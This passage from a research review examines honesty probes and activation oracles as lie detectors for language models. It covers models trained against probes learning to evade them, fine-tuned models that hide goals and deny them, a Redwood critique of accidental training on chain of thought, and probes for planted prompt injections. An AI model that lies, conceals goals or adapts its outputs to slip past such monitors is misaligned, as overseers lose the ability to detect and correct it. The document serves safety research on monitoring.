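Cundy and Gleave conclude that training with a lie detector is safest when the detector's recall exceeds 90%, the algorithm doesn't explore on its own, the KL penalty is strong and the reference model is honest. They also recommend using a held-out monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the one used for labelling. These conditions may be hard to meet in the largest training runs, where developers tend to use a weak KL penalty (a small β). It is also unclear how the results scale, because detectors get better in larger models, with AUROC rising from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion, but larger models may also need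 fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a more accurate reward model, the detector needed higher recall before the trained model became honest. They used a single dataset and simulated labellers, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other settings.

### Rewards from a frozen copy of the model

Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire take the same precaution with their rewards, as does *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful training problems. With this setup, a model gains nothing by changing its own activations, but it can still evade the detector through what it writes, as Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models did.

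Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, to deal with its own false claims. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe fires, the model has to maintain, retract or correct the claim in a separate context. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, then grade the attempt:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

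The original model judges legibility and relevance. Because the three factors multiply, strange text that happens to please the probe earns little.

After 360 training steps, the whole system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 13 points came from correcting and retracting claims, and 35 came from the model making fewer false claims after those corrections and retractions were inserted into its answer. The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 attempts for each suspect claim and keeping the one the probes rate best. The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the reduction didn't come simply from saying less.

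Prasad and colleagues then ran their probes on the trained model's own activations. When corrections went into the answer, the two monitoring probes, whose scores were never used as rewards, together caught 56% of false claims, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. When corrections were left out of the answer, the figures were 61% and 88%. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, but there it scored claims that a stronger model had already marked out, so we can't tell from this comparison whether training reduced recall, or by how much.

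Training had put direct pressure on the reward probes, so their results are more informative. Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 attempts, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's, and the success rates were essentially the same. This shows that the probes still rank attempts well, but not that their scores still mean the same thing at a fixed threshold. The result also comes from a single random seed.

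Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier for the model than evading the probe, but say more training could change this. The incentives probably also help explain why they got a better result than Cundy and Gleave did with a weak detector. Cundy and Gleave's labels ranked an undetected lie above the truth. In Prasad and colleagues' set-up, a false correction has no such advantage and benefits the model only if the probe makes a mistake.

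A frozen copy doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* found that a probe can be accurate on held-out examples and still give almost the same score to everything the model currently writes, which leaves almost no signal for reinforcement learning.

### What AI companies do

Anthropic uses interpretability to audit models before release. In May 2026, it described a tool in which one model translates activations into text and another reconstructs the activations from that text, and reported using it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). The tool resembles the thorough ones that Goodfire would reserve for testing, but using it in an audit does not commit Anthropic to keeping it out of training.

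Nanda thinks the use of interpretability in such audits is still experimental. He would be very surprised if companies used model internals in frontier training soon, because changing their training software would be a lot of trouble for an uncertain gain. Another participant in the discussion estimated that adding a probe's score to reinforcement learning would take a few days at most. If that is right, whether companies do it depends mainly on whether they want to.

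A company can also accidentally train on a signal it meant to keep separate. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for doing this with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but welcomes its openness about the mistake. Redwood warns that companies could make the same mistake with other signals in many ways, and that the resulting evaluations can be badly misleading. The mistake would happen with a probe if one team selected training data by the probe's scores while another team still treated the probe as held out.

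## How to test a probe after the model has been trained against probes

A company that has trained a model against a probe, deliberately or by accident, can train a fresh probe on the resulting model. It then has to test the fresh probe on reliably labelled examples from situations like those where the monitor will run. Such examples are harder to get for deception than for toxicity, because the same false sentence may be a lie, a mistake or a character's line in a story.

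### Finding known cases of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, call this the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They want to detect strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. Developers can measure flattery and other misleading habits from outputs, but a strategic deceiver may behave honestly whenever it suspects a test. To label an example as strategic deception, a researcher must know the model's beliefs and goals as well as its output.

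Some deception is closer to a reflex than a strategy. A dog that whines at the door without needing to go out may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, a reflex is more likely. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice misleads Alice, but probably isn't trying to make her believe anything in particular. Smith and colleagues suggest making small changes to such scenarios to check whether the model's behaviour depends on what the other party believes. Reflexes and strategies may have little in common inside the network, so a probe's success at detecting one is weak evidence that it can detect the other.

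Many test sets get models to lie by giving them a role. In one scenario from MASK, the honesty benchmark that the Zurich and Tübingen researchers used, the model plays a secret service agent and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, along with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The answer counts as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. When they asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher, but it rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

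This may partly explain why the Zurich and Tübingen researchers' dishonesty probes did poorly on MASK. Suppose the model represents 54% of the supposed lies as fiction, so a perfect lie detector scores them like honest answers. The detector would rank the other 46% above honest answers every time and the fictional ones above them half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, the same as the fresh probe's score on the original model.

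A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini almost always dropped its MASK roles when told that it could stop role-playing, but it was hard to talk out of the claim that it was Qwen. They conclude that Gemini had probably come to believe this, in which case its false answers about its identity were honest.

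Liars' Bench, the source of the labelled lies in the honesty experiments, uses a broader definition than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues describe it as counting any statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not the model means to mislead. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but someone still has to establish what the model believes. One part of the benchmark asks a question about hazardous knowledge and warns that a correct answer would help the user do harm. If the model answers wrongly with the warning but correctly without it, the wrong answer counts as a lie. On an early version, Gemma-3-27B often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so the answer was unlikely to deceive anyone. A later version uses less heavy-handed prompts.

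Researchers can also label a response as deceptive when the model says in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but the method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't state its intention. A probe could then do well by detecting language about deceiving, and the test wouldn't show what other deception it misses. An agent's actions may provide better evidence. If it deletes a file and then reports that the file is untouched, the deletion helps to show what it knew when it made the report.

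### Probes that fail when no model is hiding anything

Good labels aren't enough if the test data differ from what the monitor will process. Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fitted most of them without any very long prompts, then tested them on prompts where a similar request came before, after or between large amounts of program code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each probe kept the same threshold throughout:

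| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, fitted on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention probe can handle longer prompts than a probe that averages all tokens equally, but it can still miss a short request if the prompt is long enough. Suppose it gives each of the 20 tokens in a request 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request then has 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token prompt where the rest is code, so the probe's score depends almost entirely on the code.

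Taking the highest moving average avoids the dilution but causes many false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected applies attention within ten-token windows and uses the highest-scoring window. Fitting an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute as fitting on short ones. The selected probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model gave a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

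A probe can also score well on a test without detecting what it is meant to detect. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that detect instructions planted in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. The standard test compares moments when the agent has just read planted text with other moments in the same attacked runs. They fitted a classifier that had no access to the model and used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to that of the probes.

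Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with its clean twin, the same moment of the same task without the planted text. Against the twins, the seven numbers reached only 0.65 to 0.75. The usual probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins, even in applications they had been fitted on. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean twins to the training data, along with harmless notices formatted like attacks and attacks without the formatting. The table gives medians over six open models, using the same type of classifier throughout:

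| | Familiar applications, standard data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, standard data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless notices formatted like attacks flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Other harmless instructions flagged | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without the formatting flagged | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
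| Attacks that fooled the agent flagged | 91% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

The last row uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal material in the applications used for training. Matched data removed most false alarms everywhere, but in new applications the probe missed many more attacks that lacked the formatting. How well it detected attacks there also varied by model.

Shortcuts of this kind are especially misleading after probe-based training. Suppose the false answers in a developer's data are shorter than the true ones. A fresh probe may learn to detect length. Training against an honesty probe does not reward the model for hiding length, so the fresh probe's AUROC would be the same before and after that training, even if the training had erased honesty from the activations. A developer can check for this by fitting a classifier to lengths and positions alone, and can reduce the problem by pairing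 each false answer with a true one that is otherwise similar.

### Broad training data for lie detection

Probes fitted on enough varied data can transfer to quite different situations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, half of them containing a statement the model should know is false. Almost all of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on which model processes the text. Using a strong language model as the standard, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

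In most of the conversations, a user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" after a true or false answer, and the assistant replies yes or no. All four combinations occur, so neither the first answer nor the reply alone predicts the label. To test a new conversation, the tester fills in each reply in turn and subtracts one probe score from the other. Suppose a tense but honest conversation scores 5 with either reply, and a deceptive one scores 3 with the false reply and 1 with the true one. The differences are 0 and 2, because subtracting cancels the effect of the conversation's general tone.

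Hollinsworth and colleagues applied the probes without refitting to two collections of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the system prompt told the agent to pursue a harmful side task that the user hadn't asked for. Their best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, while the strongest language models monitoring only the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model they tested, one probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than the large open model Kimi K3 did as a monitor.

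The probes never trained on these tasks, so they can't have learned shortcuts specific to those tasks. The comparison still gives the probes an advantage, because they read activations from a model that had just processed the secret instruction, while the text monitors couldn't read the system prompt. The text monitors also couldn't read the agent's reasoning, which many monitors do in practice. Since the agents were following instructions, the result doesn't settle Smith and colleagues' question about strategic deception.

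Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody could identify from the visible text. In one test, they kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then gave the model a hint towards another answer. If it switched without mentioning the hint, they treated the new answer as a lie. They had set the threshold to flag 5% of honest conversations in their own data. On all but the two models with the fewest active parameters, their largest probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. On those two, the probes that read many tokens and layers together flagged 20% to 97% of the honest answers, so the threshold was useless there. In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. All four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98 at telling false answers from truthful ones, except on the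 smallest model.

The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. Probes fitted to each version had to distinguish false denials of its own goal from true denials of the others' goals. The median AUROC was 0.91, but at a 2% false positive rate the median recall was only 40%. Seven of the versions came from an earlier study, whose best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, while the new probe reached 0.94 on a similar comparison. A weak result from one probe is poor evidence that the information is missing from the activations.

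One of the eight versions promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal. When the system prompt marked the user as a free-tier user, the model behaved like the original, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal in this situation. If so, the probe is right not to flag the denials, but a developer who tested only free-tier conversations would miss the goal.

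None of these tests involved training a model against a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only the false denials where the chain of thought revealed the goal. They removed the reasoning before running the probes on the conversation, but because of this selection, the test can't measure how well the probes detect a goal that the model never puts into words.

### Activation oracles and the independence of a second reader

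In December 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question in ordinary language, such as "What is the secret word?" The system adds the examined model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions.

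Anthropic trained oracles to answer questions about how a model would behave under a hidden system prompt, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict what came before or after the token that an activation belonged to. The oracles then had to uncover things that other models had learned in fine-tuning, such as a secret word that a model hints at but never states. They matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such tasks, without having trained on those models' activations.

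An oracle differs from a probe in its training data and in how it processes activations, so a change that defeats one may not defeat the other. But both depend on the same activations, so both will fail if the activations no longer contain the information. An oracle trained before the model was trained against probes is also held out, and representation drift can affect it just as it can affect a held-out probe.

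Oracles may also draw conclusions that the model never drew, a problem small probes mostly avoid. Anthropic warns that an oracle might combine several things a model has noticed about a user and conclude that the user is Irish, even though the model hadn't. An honesty oracle could likewise work out that an answer is false when the model had failed to notice. Flagging the answer would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model lied. Anthropic adds that an oracle may make up a plausible answer, and that each question takes more computation than producing the activation did.

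Hollinsworth and colleagues gave an oracle from Transluce, a research organisation, the same denials as their probes. It had trained on the original Qwen model. The table compares the two readers on five of the eight versions, with recall at a 2% false positive rate:

| What the model conceals | Probe: AUROC | Probe: recall | Oracle: AUROC | Oracle: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 | 99% |
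| Assuming that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.99 | 92% |
| Favouring itself in comparisons of AI assistants | 0.90 | 17% | 0.93 | 44% |
| Praising the work of apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 13% |
| Answering maths questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.80 | 6% |

Adding the oracle helps a great deal for gender but hardly at all for maths, where the probe caught 13 of 282 lies and the oracle caught 18. Together they caught at most 31, or 11%.

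Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the maths model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal until it has acted on it. When they put one of its wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but the wrong answer may have made the lie easier to detect for another reason. Two methods of reading activations can also miss the same problem, so their agreement doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

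Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler check. After each denial, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared its probabilities of answering yes and no. The check's median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the probe's. But it depends on how the model answers questions about itself, which further training could easily change.

### A worked assessment

Suppose an airline's customer-service model sometimes tells customers that a refund has gone through when the payment system has rejected it. A developer trains the model against a continuously updated honesty probe and then wants to monitor it with a freshly trained one.

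She first tests the fresh probe on 500 stored true answers and 500 stored false ones, similar to the data she fitted it on. Its AUROC is 0.98, the same as for a fresh probe on the original model, and it catches 72% of the false answers at a 1% false positive rate. The activations therefore still contain something that separates these answers, so refitting could still work. But a classifier that uses only answer length reaches an AUROC of 0.85, so the probe may be relying on length. The threshold is also imprecise because 1% of 500 true answers is only five, and the real false positive rate could easily be half or twice what she intended.

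Next she obtains 1,000 pairs of conversations about hotel bookings from another company. Both conversations in a pair have the same question, system log and answer length, but only one answer agrees with the log. The AUROC is 0.96 for both the trained and the original model. She can now claim that the probe detects more than length or the topic of refunds, and that the training did little to weaken detection on these texts. But at the old threshold, the probe flags 6% of the true answers. When she resets the threshold to flag 1% of them, it catches 58% of the false ones. People wrote all these answers, so she still doesn't know whether the probe detects lies that the model tells of its own accord.

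To find out, she needs ground truth from the model's behaviour. She runs 20,000 simulated conversations in which the payment system always rejects the refund. In 160 of them, the model tells the customer the refund has gone through. Some of these may be mistakes, so she removes the customer's complaints from each of the 160 conversations and replays it ten times with a neutral request to report the refund's status. In 120 cases the model correctly reports the rejection every time, and she counts its original claim as a lie. She sets the other 40 aside.

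With a threshold that flags 1% of the honest answers, the probe catches 54 of the 120 lies, or 45% (95% confidence interval about 36% to 54%). This test removes the doubt about stored text, because the model told these lies itself and she found them without using the probe. The first test's estimate of 72% was far too high.

The same simulation with the original model produces 900 lies, and a fresh probe fitted to that model catches 67% of them. The trained model lies much less often, but a larger share of its lies go undetected. Training may have made its lies harder to detect, or it may have removed the ones that were easiest to detect. She can check by running the 120 conversations through the original model. If the original model's probe also catches about 45% of the lies, they were probably hard to detect all along. If it catches many more, training has probably made them harder to detect.

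Finally, she asks an activation oracle whether each answer was truthful, using a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers. The oracle catches 60 of the 120 lies:

| | Oracle flags the lie | Oracle misses the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the lie | 42 | 12 |
| Probe misses the lie | 18 | 48 |

The oracle reduces her dependence on one kind of classifier. Together, the oracle and the probe catch 72 lies, or 60%, with up to twice as many false alarms. But they tend to miss the same lies. The oracle catches only 18 of the 66 lies that the probe missed. It catches half of all the lies, so it would have caught about 33 of those 66 if its misses were unrelated to the probe's.

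When the developer has no log to check against, this overlap can lead her to underestimate the number of lies. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes, and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. If the developer checked every alarm by hand and applied this method to the two readers, she would estimate 54 × 60 / 42, or about 77 lies. The estimate is well below the actual 120 because the method assumes that the two readers miss lies independently, when in fact they tend to miss the same ones.

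With all four kinds of evidence, she can claim that the two readers together catch roughly 60% of the model's lies about rejected refunds in conversations like her simulations. She has no such figure for lies about lost luggage, or for a group of customers whom the model treats differently, as the Bird Labs model does. Adding a third reader of the activations wouldn't provide one, so she would have to simulate those conversations too, with outcomes she can check.
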